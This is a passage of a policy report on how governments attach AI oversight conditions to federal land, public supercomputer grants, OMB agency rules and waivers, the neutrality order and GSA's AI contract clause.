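AI developers can raise enormous sums without the government, so they might refuse land or loans that came with testing. The Paducah project's backers, for example, plan to spend more than $100 billion of private money, which suggests that they could have afforded to build elsewhere. But they chose a federal site, which already had transmission capacity, water and fiber connections, so developers might accept testing to get a site like it.

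Federal land may also become more valuable as other sites become harder to use. SEJ's *Trump Admin Is Repurposing Federal Land for A.I. Data Centers* (2026) reports that the administration is turning to federal land partly to overcome growing local opposition to data centers. A company that has lost two zoning disputes might accept a testing requirement that it would have rejected if it could easily build elsewhere.

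Whether a company accepts a federal site depends on the combined cost of the conditions. Suppose the site lets the company open a data center six months earlier than the alternative would, and each month is worth $400 million in profit, or $2.4 billion in total. If testing would cost the company $250 million in staff time and delays, and the clean power rule another $2 billion, it should take the site. If the clean power rule would cost $2.3 billion, the conditions would total $2.55 billion and the company should decline, so the government would lose the testing as well. If testing were the only condition, the company would accept even if the site saved it just one month.

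These numbers are invented, but they suggest that a government mainly seeking testing should be careful about adding other conditions. The 2025 offer asked for testing, hourly matching of clean power, American chips and spare computing for small firms, while charging the full market price for the land. The offer ended before any company had to say publicly whether the land was worth those terms.

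The companies most willing to accept a testing condition may be those that need it least. OpenAI and Anthropic had already agreed to testing without getting land, so the same duty in a lease would have changed little for them at first. A developer determined to avoid evaluators could build on private land. A lease would help later if a company that had volunteered under one chief executive wanted to stop under another. The company could leave a voluntary program by sending a letter, but to end a testing duty in a lease, it would have to give up the data center or persuade the government to change the terms.

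## Safety terms in grants of public computing time

The January 2025 land offer would have asked data center owners to plan to share spare computing capacity with start-ups and small firms. Governments in the United States, Britain and the European Union already give away time on public supercomputers, and California plans to. Recipients get hours on a machine instead of money. The operator keeps the machine and can stop a project midway.

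### How a grant of computing time works

Most programs measure computing time in GPU hours. GPUs are the processors that do most AI work, and a job that runs on 100 of them for ten hours uses 1,000 GPU hours.

The US National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) began as a pilot in January 2024 under the National Science Foundation (NSF). *Getting Access to NAIRR Pilot Resources* (Dahan, Michael and colleagues, 2026) describes how the pilot grants computing time. Applicants write up to three pages on what they want to study and how they calculated the hours they need. At least two reviewers read each proposal, and a committee that includes every computing provider matches successful proposals to machines, sometimes granting less time than requested. Applicants hear within three months. Those who succeed have 12 months to use the time and must report on their progress.

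Another NSF program, ACCESS, allocates time on some of the same machines. It reviews large requests more closely than small ones. For most grants, it releases the second half of the time only after the recipient files a progress report, as with a milestone payment.

If the operator suspends a project that has used 30,000 of its 100,000 GPU hours, the project loses the other 70,000, and the operator has no money to recover. The government also loses little by stopping the project, because somebody else can use the time, so the soft budget constraint hardly applies. But once a team has finished training its model, it has little to lose except its next grant.

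Detecting a violation of the safety terms is harder than enforcing them. An operator can see from usage logs that a job is running on 500 GPUs, but not what the resulting model will be able to do. To learn that, the operator would have to test the model or question the people training it.

### What the four programs require

The UK AI Research Resource includes two supercomputers, Isambard-AI and Dawn. The public funder UK Research and Innovation (UKRI) decides who gets time on Isambard-AI (STFC, *DRI Cybersecurity Workshop*, 2024), and the University of Bristol runs the machine. In the EU, a public body, the EuroHPC Joint Undertaking (EuroHPC JU), oversees 19 "AI Factories", which combine supercomputers with technical help for users. California's CalCompute is only a plan.

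| | US: NAIRR | UK: Isambard-AI | EU: AI Factories | California: CalCompute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eligibility | US-based researchers and educators, some companies | UK researchers, including in industry | Researchers, public bodies and companies in the EU and associated countries | Undecided |
| Ethics or safety review | None among the review criteria | No general review in the access terms; ethics approval for extremist material | None among the scoring criteria | Undecided |
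| Publication | Results must be open | Results must be free to all | Final report and help with publicity | Undecided |
| Security | Varies by provider | Export controls, due diligence, approved data locations | Location rules; no military use under the 2024 call | Undecided |
| Monitoring | Progress reports | Information on request | Final report | Undecided |
| Penalties | Under ACCESS rules, suspension or loss of access | Suspension, halted jobs, loss of access | A missing report could bar future bids under the 2024 call | Undecided |

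The British terms come closest to a safety duty. The University of Bristol's *Access Terms* require users to run any AI in accordance with "any governmental guidance, regulations and/or law". Guidance is not normally binding, so this wording could make voluntary advice on testing dangerous models a contractual duty for every user, without a new statute. But the wording is vague enough that users would have to work out which guidance applied, and the terms don't name a test that a model must pass.

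Bristol has strong powers to enforce those terms. It can require information about users' data and results to check compliance, and suspend anyone who seems to be breaking the rules. It can also halt a program to protect the machine or other users' work, and end access if someone's use creates a security risk to "any third party". A project training a model to break into other people's computers might well pose such a risk. The Bristol Centre for Supercomputing's *Acceptable Use Policy* adds that users should expect suspension while staff investigate a serious breach, and that staff may tell the agency that awarded the time.

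Bristol can also change Isambard-AI's terms on its own by posting a new version and giving advance notice of any material change. The university could therefore add or remove a testing duty within weeks, whereas the Commerce Department needed Intel's signature to rewrite a CHIPS award.

The UKRI grant that pays for the machine requires UKRI and Bristol to identify ethical issues in "the Project" and bring them to the relevant approval body. However, the definitions in the University of Bristol's *Schedule 1* exclude users' own research from "the Project", so the duty covers running the supercomputer and managing accounts, but not the models people train on it. This exclusion is sensible in that many users work at universities with their own ethics committees. But a committee used to reviewing medical trials may know little about AI models, and a start-up may have no committee.

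American security rules concern the user more than the model. According to the NAIRR pilot's FAQ page, privacy and security protections differ between providers. ACCESS's *Acceptable Use Policy* (2025) requires project leaders to ensure that nobody on the team is subject to a federal research-security ban, and requires users to report security breaches immediately. Providers can suspend or terminate access. NLR, a national laboratory, does this in stages. Under its *Inappropriate Use Policy*, a user loses access after a third incident for at least a month while the parties agree on a remedy.

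The EU's general duties are lighter. Users must acknowledge the support, contribute to publicity events and file a report, according to EuroHPC JU's *FAQs*. In an earlier call for proposals, EuroHPC JU (2024) also made applicants promise not to use their results for military purposes. EuroHPC JU would have had trouble detecting a breach, because the main check was a report written by the users.

Publication duties can conflict with safety. A NAIRR team must make its research products openly available, and Isambard-AI users must share useful results with the public. If a team discovered an easy way to remove a model's safeguards, these terms would encourage the team to publish the method. Isambard-AI's terms have no stated exception for dangerous findings, although export controls would keep some of them private.

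California has no terms to compare yet. The California Legislature's *CA SB53*, the 2025 law behind CalCompute, calls for a 14-member consortium to design a public computing cluster for AI that is "safe, ethical, equitable, and sustainable". The consortium's report is due by January 1, 2027, and must recommend rules for using the cluster and a way to choose users and projects, according to the UC CalCompute Coalition's *Coalition Research*. A safety condition would fit naturally among those recommendations. But the consortium cannot form until the Legislature provides money, and the coalition, which campaigns for the project, reported in spring 2026 that the Legislature had provided none. The State of California's *Report Section 11546.8 of the Government Code*, an entry in the official list of required reports, shows no filing.

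No refusal or suspension on AI safety grounds appears to have become public in any of these programs. This is only weak evidence that none has happened. ACCESS, for example, publishes the projects it approves but keeps requests and reviewers' comments confidential, so it could reject a proposal on safety grounds without the public learning of it.

### Safety research as a priority

Much of what these programs describe as safety is a preference for funding safety research, which gives extra computing time to people who study the subject. A safety duty would apply to everyone who uses the machine, including a team training a model to read cancer scans.

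The first NAIRR Pilot call favored projects on "Safe, Secure and Trustworthy AI", such as testing AI systems and making them less vulnerable to attack. Health care and education projects could also apply, and the call did not require them to test for safety. By May 2024, safety was one of several subject areas in ALCF's *NAIRR Program*, a notice from a computing center at Argonne National Laboratory. The January 2026 list of focus areas no longer used the word "safety", but it still included research to improve AI "interpretability, security and trust".

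The research probably changed less than the wording, because interpretability, the study of how models work internally, is a large part of AI safety. The same goals appeared again in September 2026, when NSF awarded $35 million over five years for a center to run NAIRR permanently (Bruch 2026, *Strengthening America's AI Ecosystem*). Still, in two years officials moved safety from the program's main theme to part of one focus area just by writing new calls for proposals, which would not have affected researchers who already had grants.

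UKRI lists AI safety research among the purposes of Britain's Isambard-AI supercomputer. In its first year, the machine supported about 1,000 projects and more than 4,000 users across fields that included AI safety, according to Scientific Computing World's *Isambard-AI marks first year with 1,000 research projects and major AI breakthroughs*. UKRI also has a route that offers time to projects that will "expand AI capabilities", according to a notice reposted in Startup Networks' *Isambard-AI and Dawn AIRR supercomputers innovator route*.

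The EU promotes ethical AI in its grants of computing time but does not score proposals separately on ethics. The legal basis for the AI Factories, in the Official Journal of the European Union (2024), refers to "trustworthy and ethical AI", and the program for scientists has a stated focus on ethical AI. Under EuroHPC JU's *Call for Proposals for AI for Science and Collaborative EU Projects* (2025), reviewers assess excellence, innovation and impact, and the quality of the plan. A reviewer could mark down an unethical project under one of these headings, but a brilliant proposal could still make up for a careless approach to risk.

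Safety research and safety requirements can support each other. Officials can't require a reliable test for dangerous abilities until someone has developed one, and a researcher with free computing time might do so.

### Faster access for start-ups

The EU has loosened its requirements most clearly. In 2024, two independent experts scored every proposal in the program for AI and data-intensive projects. An applicant needed at least 3 out of 5 on each of three criteria and at least 10 out of 15 overall. Successful applicants could start no sooner than about a month after the deadline.

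The Council, which represents the member states, wanted dedicated access for start-ups and small firms, according to EU Reporter's *Digital technology*. In April 2025, EuroHPC JU opened a "Playground" route that gives access in two working days. Staff check eligibility and technical feasibility, then admit applicants in the order they applied, according to EuroHPC JU's *Playground Access to AI factories* (2025). A "Fast Lane" offers up to 50,000 GPU hours, with approval in four working days. A panel of experts still reviews requests from companies that want more. Small AI firms pay nothing, and applicants through the industrial routes can use up to 30 percent of EuroHPC JU's share of computing time.

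This removed a layer of scrutiny but not a safety test, because the 2024 experts had no safety criterion to apply. The old process also handled larger grants, up to 50,000 node hours, with several GPUs in each node. For a small company trying out an idea, a month's wait may be a worse problem than the cost of renting a few processors.

A two-day review limits the safety checks officials could add later. A reviewer could ask an applicant three questions about risk in that time, but could hardly arrange an independent evaluation. NAIRR has a similar route for small first projects, which it aims to review within two weeks, so any safety check there would also have to be short.

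### How the grants compare with frontier training

The largest grant with a published ceiling is British. A notice reposted in Startup Networks' *AIRR compute opportunity AI open access* offered up to 1.4 million GPU hours on Isambard-AI over six or 12 months. At a commercial price of $3 an hour, that time would be worth $4.2 million, a large sum for a university laboratory.

It is much less impressive next to what a leading AI developer needs. The largest AI Factories will have about 25,000 advanced processors each, according to EuroHPC JU's *AI Factories Access Policy* (2025). The Council of the EU's *Council Regulation (EU) 2026/150* (2026) describes the best of them as suited mainly to "middle-range" models, and estimates that the next frontier models will need at least three to four times as many processors. The last column below shows how long each grant would last on a cluster of 75,000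 processors.

| Route | Maximum GPU hours | Period | Time on 75,000 processors |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK Gateway | 10,000 | 3 months | 8 minutes |
| EU Fast Lane | 50,000 | 3 months | 40 minutes |
| UK Innovator | 150,000 | 6 months | 2 hours |
| UK AI open access | 1,400,000 | 6 or 12 months | 19 hours |

Counting operations, the individual calculations a processor performs, gives a similar result. Suppose each GPU performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, a reasonable rate for the chips in Isambard-AI. A grant of 1.4 million GPU-hours, the largest size in Britain, would then provide about 2 × 10^24 operations. SB 53 defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations, so a developer would need about 50 such grants to reach the threshold. If it could train an equally good model with a fifth of the computation, it would still need about ten.

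NAIRR has no fixed limit on requests, but its hardware limits how much computing it can grant. The federally supported machines on its January 2026 list had 1,360 GPUs of Nvidia's H100 generation. Running all of them continuously for a year, at the same rate, would provide about 17 percent of 10^26 operations. OpenAI and Anthropic participate in the program as suppliers that give researchers access to their models, so a safety duty on NAIRR's users would not affect how either company trains its models.

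Such a duty would reach universities, small companies and people who adapt existing models. Some of that work carries risks. Removing the safeguards from an existing model, for example, can take far fewer than 10,000 GPU hours.

Public computing may soon reach larger developers. In July 2026, EuroHPC JU asked for bids to build up to seven "AI gigafactories" able to support frontier training. The EU and its member states will buy computing time from them in advance, according to EuroHPC JU's *The EuroHPC Joint Undertaking launches the AI Gigafactories Call* (2026). EuroHPC JU plans to choose the winners in early 2027, and the sites should open within 18 months of selection. Officials could require model testing as a condition of using the time they buy. But they expect more than €20 billion of private investment, so a developer that disliked the terms might be able to buy time at the same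 site as an ordinary customer.

### The argument over stricter terms

In 2023, a federal task force designing NAIRR wanted much more oversight than the pilot's review criteria now include. It called for an ethics advisory board and public criteria for ethics reviews, according to Nextgov's *AI Research Task Force Votes to Send Final Report to Congress, President* (2023). Nextgov's *Plan for Federal AI Research and Development Resource Emphasizes Diversity in Innovation* (2023) reported that the task force also wanted reviewers to consider civil rights and users to receive ethics training.

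The task force thought a public resource should set an example for responsible research. Operators can also enforce conditions on computing time more easily than almost any other conditions, and they could use small projects to learn which safety checks work before the gigafactories open.

One objection is that safety reviews would burden researchers, most of whom pose little risk. Suppose a full review takes 20 hours of work, split between the applicant and the reviewers. Reviewing NAIRR's roughly 900 projects so far would take 18,000 hours, or about ten years of full-time work for one person. If 18 of the projects were risky, that would be 1,000 hours of work for each risky project.

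A short screening form would save most of this time. If every applicant spent 15 minutes on the form and 5 percent of projects then needed a full review, the total would fall to 1,125 hours. The form would miss applicants who lied, but the operator could suspend any it later caught.

The questions would have to cover the subject of the research as well as its size. ACCESS already gives larger requests more scrutiny, which makes sense for rationing scarce computing time. For safety, a 5,000-hour project to improve a model's hacking skills may deserve more attention than a million-hour climate simulation. Bristol already requires researchers who need to handle content that could radicalize people to get written permission from an ethics committee first. It could extend this rule to research on dangerous biology or cyberattacks without delaying everyone else.

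Stricter terms would not cover the largest developers, as critics say, at least until the gigafactories open. Applicants who failed a review could also rent processors commercially. At $3 an hour, all the computing time in a British Gateway grant would cost them only $30,000. SB 53 separately imposes transparency duties on the largest developers, whether or not they use public machines.

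## White House rules for agencies that buy and use AI, and their waivers

The US government buys a great deal of AI as well as subsidizing it. Federal agencies reported 3,611 uses of AI for 2025, according to Government Executive's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026). That count excludes the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies. The White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) tells agencies how to manage these systems. Its instructions bind agencies, not companies, so they become oversight conditions only when an agency writes them into a contract.

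### How the rules reach a vendor

OMB has issued its main rules in pairs, with one memorandum on using AI and another on buying it. In 2024 the Biden administration issued *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence* (M-24-10) and *Advancing the Responsible Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (M-24-18). In April 2025 the Trump administration replaced them with *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (M-25-21) and *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (M-25-22).

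Suppose an agency wants to buy a system that screens loan applications. OMB requires the agency to test it first, but the vendor may refuse to hand over its code or model. The agency can then query the system and study the outputs, or send the vendor test data and get the results back. The second method requires the vendor's cooperation, as does learning about later changes to the model, so the agency has to ask for both in the contract. The law firm HWG (2025) told clients that the guidance might change which contract terms agencies prefer but did not alter any private party's existing legal obligations.

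How far these rules bind a vendor depends on the people drafting the contract. M-25-21 mostly lists contract terms that agencies "should" consider, such as ones on monitoring and evaluation. According to the National Law Review, M-25-22 applies to solicitations issued at least 180 days after the memo, or from the end of September 2025. *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (GAO, 2026) reports that agency officials said they had trouble getting data scientists and other specialists to evaluate contractors' proposals. An agency that can't judge a vendor's test plan will also struggle to write good testing requirements into the contract.

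Nobody outside the government can enforce the rules directly. OMB states in M-25-21 that the memo creates no rights or obligations for the public, so a person wrongly flagged by a government AI system would have to sue under some other law.

### What survived the change of government

President Trump revoked Biden's main AI order in January 2025, but OMB kept much of the system that Biden officials had built under it.

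| | 2024 rules | 2025 rules |
|---|---|---|
| Uses covered | "Rights-impacting" and "safety-impacting" AI | One category, "high-impact" AI |
| Testing, impact assessment, monitoring, training, human oversight | Required | Required |
| Independent evaluation | A separate practice | Part of the impact assessment |
| Discrimination | Agencies had to assess and reduce unfair effects | Agencies describe plans to reduce harms such as unlawful discrimination |
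| People affected | Appeal, notice and, where practicable, a way to opt out | Appeal |
| Deadline | December 1, 2024 | April 3, 2026 |
| More time | Extensions of up to a year | No extension procedure |
| Waivers | Granted by the agency's Chief AI Officer | Granted by the agency's Chief AI Officer |

Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology, an advocacy group, sees this continuity as a sign of wide support for guardrails. OMB also had less freedom to drop the subject because the AI in Government Act of 2020 required it to issue guidance, and Congress later required agencies to publish annual inventories of their AI. Neither requirement specified how strict the practices had to be. Similarly, the CHIPS Act banned "material expansion" but left Commerce to define it.

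The definition of high-impact AI matters more than the list of required practices, because an agency can skip all of them for a use that falls outside the definition. AI is high-impact if its output is "a principal basis" for a decision or action with a significant effect on rights or safety. Valerie Wirtschafter of the Brookings Institution called this definition extremely narrow in FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB*. Biden's OMB had used the same phrase, but its 2024 list of uses presumed to be covered also included AI that would "significantly influence" a decision. The 2025 list includes only AI that serves as a principal basis for one, which makes it easier for an agency to exclude a tool that ranks cases for an officer to review.

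Sorelle Friedler, a computer scientist who worked on the Biden rules and later wrote *The OMB Artificial Intelligence Memoranda* (2025), prefers to test whether the AI is part of the decision-making process at all. That test would be easier to apply, but it would also cover a program that summarizes a file before an official reads it. Agencies would therefore have to do many more assessments, some for trivial uses.

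### The minimum practices

M-25-21 contains seven minimum practices for high-impact AI. Most of them leave the agency some discretion.

| Practice | What the agency must do | Where it has discretion |
|---|---|---|
| Testing | Test the system before deployment and plan how to reduce risks | The vendor may run the tests |
| Impact assessment | Document the purpose, data, costs and effects on privacy and civil rights; an official signs to accept the risk | The independent reviewer works for the same agency |
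| Monitoring | Look for failures and changes after deployment | Testing and human review "where feasible" |
| Training | Train and assess the people who operate the system | The agency sets the schedule |
| Human oversight | Provide oversight suited to the use, with a fail-safe | Fail-safe "when practicable" |
| Appeal | Offer a timely human review and a chance to appeal | "When appropriate" |
| Feedback | Let users and the public comment | "Where appropriate" |

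These are mostly what Bulfone and colleagues call soft-coded conditions. OMB attached a much harder rule to them, requiring agencies to "safely discontinue" any high-impact use that did not comply by April 3, 2026. But the official who would have to switch off a system usually works for the agency that wants to keep it, which recreates the soft budget constraint inside the government.

Human oversight may be the hardest practice to sustain. In October 2026, an Agriculture Department technology official said staff cuts had made keeping a human in the loop "untenable" (Will, 2026, *Keeping a human in the AI loop is ‘untenable’ due to cuts*). Agencies also use human review as a reason to avoid the other practices. *The Influence of AI on Human Decisions in DHS Surveillance* (Froude, 2026) argues that the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) keeps tools out of the stricter category by pointing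 to the person who checks the output, and that this defense rests on a fallacy. OMB's text partly supports this argument, because it allows AI to be classified as high-impact whether or not a human oversees the decision.

### How a waiver works

An agency's Chief AI Officer can waive one or more practices for a particular system after consulting other relevant officials. The officer can't delegate this power and doesn't need OMB's approval. To grant a waiver, the officer must find in writing, based on a risk assessment of that system in its context, that compliance would increase overall risks to safety or rights or create "an unacceptable impediment to critical agency operations".

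A waiver has no expiration date, but the officer must certify each year that it is still valid, reassess it if circumstances change significantly, and can revoke it at any time. The agency must send OMB the scope, justification and evidence within 30 days, and it publishes a summary with the justification. If the agency leaves the system out of its public inventory, OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025) still requires it to publish how many systems have waivers and how many practices it waived for each.

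This procedure is fairly strict on paper. Its main weakness is that Chief AI Officers, who decide whether a safeguard gets in the way, are also responsible for spreading the technology. A White House fact sheet described them as "change agents and AI advocates", MeriTalk reported.

The Energy Department has one of the few waivers on public record, for an AI tool that Los Alamos National Laboratory uses to search documents for lessons from past work. In the entry for independent review, the department wrote that its Chief AI Officer had waived the practice and told OMB, according to FedScoop's *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready*. The department didn't state there which of the two permitted findings the officer made. It also classified the tool as not high-impact, so it didn't need a waiver. The laboratory may have been careful and documented more than it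 had to. The case is weak evidence of how an agency would justify a waiver for a system that could hurt someone.

### The easier ways out

Agencies have had little reason to use waivers, because they can avoid the practices with less paperwork. OMB presumes that certain uses are high-impact, including many in policing, immigration and benefits. An official can rebut the presumption by sending the Chief AI Officer a written explanation. OMB sees the explanation only on request, although the agency is supposed to publish a summary. Pilot programs are also exempt if they are limited in scale and duration, the Chief AI Officer certifies them, people can opt out when possible, and the agency applies the practices where practicable. Agencies must keep a central record of these certifications but don't have to publish it.

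Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) used the pilot route for a tool that captures and analyzes license plates. Tracking private vehicles over time in public places is on OMB's list of presumed high-impact uses, and ICE had labeled the tool high-impact. It became operational in September 2025. In the January 2026 inventory, every safeguard field for the tool read "in-progress". ICE had until April 3 to complete the safeguards, obtain a waiver or stop using the tool.

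DHS, ICE's parent department, did not publish an update until July. The update listed the tool as a pilot without explanation and removed the safeguard entries, according to FedScoop's *Homeland Security’s updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers* (2026). ICE may have cut the program back to a limited trial, but the tool had been in operation for about seven months by the deadline, and a driver passing a camera can hardly opt out. If ICE had asked for a waiver instead, it would have had to send OMB its evidence and publish a justification.

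Customs and Border Protection, another part of DHS, lowered the rating of a mobile identity tool for travelers without explaining why and erased the safeguard information it had published. Tom Bowman of the Center for Democracy & Technology called this perhaps the most troubling entry in the inventory. DHS did explain its downgrade of a visa database, saying officers use it only as an advanced search tool. It also raised one airport screening tool to high-impact.

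One agency's interpretation can also affect the others. OMB's list includes screening job applicants, but FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use* (2026) reports that in August 2026 the government's personnel office said AI supporting the evaluation of applicants probably falls outside the high-impact category. An agency that follows this advice could deploy a résumé tool without a waiver. ICE had labeled its résumé screener high-impact in January and had retired it by July.

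DHS went further in a directive that took effect in September 2026, which lets the department's Chief AI Officer waive any requirement in the directive, including its ban on improper large-scale surveillance, according to FedScoop's *What’s new in Homeland Security’s updated AI policy* (2026). Bowman objected that the waiver provision requires no independent review, no notice to Congress or the public, and no end date. A waiver must be consistent with government-wide policy, so OMB's procedure should still apply to the minimum practices. But the surveillance ban is DHS's own rule, and OMB's reporting duties don't clearly cover a decision to waive it.

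### The counts from 2024 to 2026

OMB's totals depend on the date, because agencies kept adding entries to the 2024 inventory.

| | December 2024 | January 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI uses reported | 1,757 | 2,133 | 3,611 |
| Uses in the stricter category | 227 | 351 | 445 |
| Share of all uses | 13% | 16% | 12% |

The new definition may have excluded more systems, but much of the fall from 16 to 12 percent could have other causes. NASA's entries rose from 18 to 425, mainly because it began reporting research projects, and only one of its uses is high-impact. Without NASA, the latest share is about 14 percent. Agencies also reported 110 uses that they had presumed to be high-impact but then decided were not. These decisions are more direct evidence that agencies used the definition to exclude systems, though some were probably right.

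DHS relied heavily on such decisions. Its January 2026 inventory listed 51 active uses as high-impact and 46 as presumed high-impact but determined not to be, according to FedScoop's *ICE drives AI use case growth within Homeland Security* (2026). One of the 46 was a Palantir tool that helps officers find people to arrest. DHS reasoned that the tool only produced standardized address data.

Under the Biden rules, relief usually meant more time to comply. OMB gave extensions of up to a year to 206 of the 227 covered uses it had counted by December 2024, according to the government's *Executive Order 13960 AI Use Case Inventories Reference*. Even so, *AI in Action*, another government page, reports that agencies had done impact assessments for more than 80 percent of covered uses and independent evaluations for more than 70 percent. An agency could have finished most of the required practices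 for a system and still have needed an extension for the last one.

The April 2026 deadline came 16 months after the original one. FedScoop asked 28 agencies whether they had met it. The Department of Veterans Affairs has almost half of all high-impact uses. It had filled in every required field for the 90 it had deployed, including tools that help doctors review colonoscopies and breast exams, and had moved another four back to development or retired them. The Labor Department said it had paused or ended every use that didn't meet the requirements.

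Other agencies had gaps in compliance. NASA said its one high-impact use had proper guardrails, but its inventory listed the independent review as unfinished. The State Department listed no appeal process for either of its two remaining high-impact uses. The Environmental Protection Agency had not met all the requirements for its only deployed high-impact use. The Energy Department avoided the requirements for two Microsoft Copilot tools at Oak Ridge National Laboratory by reclassifying them as not high-impact. That seems reasonable for general office software, but it depends on what staff use the tools for.

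Commerce, Transportation, Justice, Health and Human Services, and DHS had neither replied nor posted an update. DHS had been working under a partial government shutdown for more than 50 days. Its agents had been using Mobile Fortify, an app for identifying people by photographing them, since May 2025. In January the app still had no finished impact assessment, fail-safe or appeal process. No public record shows that DHS suspended the app between April and July, when the department updated the inventory.

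A count of waivers alone would therefore leave out most of what happened. Some agencies did the required work, while others changed a system's label or missed the deadline. Some tools also disappeared, including an ICE program that scored immigrants on their risk of absconding. ICE had used it since 2019 and may have dropped it because of the rules or because the scores weren't useful.

### What the auditors found

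Agencies write their own inventories, so audits are a useful check. The Small Business Administration (SBA) had reported no high-impact uses. In September 2026 its inspector general found that it had no process for identifying them, according to FedScoop's *SBA gets another push to step up its AI game* (2026). The auditors pointed to a pilot program for detecting fraud in pandemic loans that was missing from the inventory. The SBA had signed a $300,000 contract with Palantir for fraud prevention in January 2026.

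The SBA's managers said the program was not high-impact, even though the model might flag loans as fraudulent. The inspector general disagreed and had the stronger case, since OMB's list specifically includes detecting fraudulent use of government services. The managers could still have claimed the pilot exemption, but the program would have belonged in the inventory anyway. The agency accepted all six of the inspector general's recommendations.

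An audit can also find full compliance without showing whether an AI system works, because an entry reading "in-progress" fills a required inventory field. GAO concluded in February 2026 that DHS's inventory contained the required information, according to EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Required Information in DHS AI Inventory; Oversight Questions Remain* (2026). Levinson-Waldman and Stafford (2026) argue in *DHS’s AI Inventory Reveals the Limits of Federal AI Transparency Law* that DHS and ICE have not met even the administration's minimal transparency standards.

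The public list omits some AI uses. At the Internal Revenue Service, 65 of 126 active uses were either too sensitive to publish or exempt as research, according to GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

### The neutrality requirement

President Trump signed an order called "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government" on July 23, 2025, the same day he ended the offer of federal land in exchange for model testing. The order sets two conditions for the large language models that agencies buy. Models must answer truthfully when users ask for facts or analysis, and they must be neutral, nonpartisan tools that don't slant their responses toward "ideological dogmas". *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025), OMB memo M-26-04, tells agencies how to apply the order. It gave them until March 11, 2026, to update their purchasing policies and requires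 new contracts to include both conditions.

This condition affects vendors more directly than the minimum practices do. It applies however the agency uses the model, so it covers even a chatbot that drafts routine emails, while the minimum practices cover about one use in eight. It also governs the product's behavior rather than the agency's procedures. If the agency ends the contract because the vendor violated the condition and did not fix the problem in time, the order makes the vendor pay to remove the model. By contrast, if a high-impact system lacks an appeal process, OMB's remedy is for the agency to stop using it.

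Checking compliance is difficult. An agency can test whether a model gets dates and figures right, but people disagree about what a neutral summary of an immigration dispute would contain. Hickok (2026) criticizes M-26-04 for letting vendors evaluate themselves and for its weak scrutiny of existing contracts. Self-evaluation lowers the probability of detection in the compliance formula. A vague standard could still influence a cautious vendor, because an official who dislikes an answer can call it a breach and the vendor might not win the argument.

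The requirement has some safety value, since a model that invents facts can do harm in a benefits office. But its main purpose is political, and a model could pass any neutrality test and still help a user write malicious software. Supporters can fairly say that a government buying a tool for its staff is entitled to specify one that doesn't lecture them. Critics can answer that changing the model for every customer may be cheaper for a vendor than maintaining a separate federal version, so the condition could affect people who never deal with the government.

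M-26-04 expires on December 11, 2027, unless OMB acts to keep it, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Memorandum on increasing public trust in artificial intelligence through unbiased AI principles*. The neutrality terms could last longer in contracts signed before then.

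## The General Services Administration's AI contract clause through three versions

The General Services Administration (GSA) is the US government's central buyer. It negotiates standing contracts with suppliers, and other agencies place orders under them without negotiating a new contract. The White House's AI rules bind only agencies, but a clause that GSA puts into these contracts binds the vendor, whichever agency places the order.

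GSA published drafts of its AI contract clause in March and June 2026 and a final text in late September, which took effect on October 19. The clause is numbered GSAR 552.239-7001, after the agency's purchasing regulation. Vendors objected to both drafts, and GSA dropped or softened many of the terms they disliked. But it kept its right to test AI systems and gave itself a broader right to suspend them than it had proposed in either draft.

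### From March to October

GSA released the first draft on March 6 through its routine process for updating supplier contracts and allowed only two weeks for comments, according to Sheppard Mullin's *GSA’s New Proposed “American AI” Clause for Schedule Contracts* (2026). It soon extended the deadline to April 3 and postponed the clause to a later contract update, GovWin's *GSA Delays Inclusion of AI Clause in Upcoming MAS Refresh* (2026) reported.

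GSA put the June draft through a fuller process, publishing it in the Federal Register, holding a public listening session in July and taking comments until August 3. The agency received more than 75, according to *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* (Will, 2026).

The table compares the three texts. An LLM is a large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots. Decommissioning costs are what an agency spends to remove a system after ending the contract because the vendor breached it.

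| Term | March draft | June draft | Final text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | Any contract for AI capabilities | Contracts in which an LLM processes government data, except common commercial products and incidental uses | Purchases in which an LLM is a material feature and handles government data, including document and productivity tools |
| Permitted government uses | Any lawful purpose | Purposes defined in the contract | No reported change |
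| Neutrality | "Commercial efforts" to be truthful and nonpartisan | A flat duty to be truthful and nonpartisan | "Reasonable efforts" to be accurate and objective |
| Government testing | Automated tests at any time; vendor must supply tools | Apparently kept | Automated tests; vendor must use best efforts to supply tools |
| Suspension | Until the vendor fixes performance problems | Same as March | At any time |
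| Notice of harmful changes | Within seven days of identifying one | Same as March | Same as March |
| Subcontractors | Vendor answers for every AI provider it uses | Separate duties for four types of supplier | Duties only for those that handle government data |
| Foreign and open models | American systems only, with no foreign components | Preference for US-controlled models; incidental foreign components allowed | Vendors need not pass foreign-control terms down to fully open models |
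| Decommissioning costs | No cap | Cap left blank for each contracting officer to fill in | Cap of 25 percent of the order |

GSA's largest concession, made in June, was to narrow the government's license to use a vendor's AI. The March draft, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (GSA, 2026), would have licensed the AI for "any lawful Government purpose" and barred the system from refusing requests on the basis of the vendor's own policies. The Pentagon was then in a dispute with Anthropic over a similar demand. The June draft limited the license to the work described in each contract, according to Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026). The Professional Services Council, a trade group for government contractors, welcomed the narrower license in its August comments (PSC, 2026).

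The scope became narrower in some ways and wider in others. A consulting firm whose staff use a chatbot to draft a report is now normally outside the clause, provided the agency is not buying or using the chatbot. Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* (2026) calls the clause "self-deleting" in such contracts, meaning that it has no effect even if an officer includes it. But the June draft had exempted LLMs built into common products such as word processors, and vendors wanted GSA to extend that exemption to business software. GSA instead expressly covered document and productivity tools, which may be where most office workers use LLMs.

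### Who answers for someone else's model

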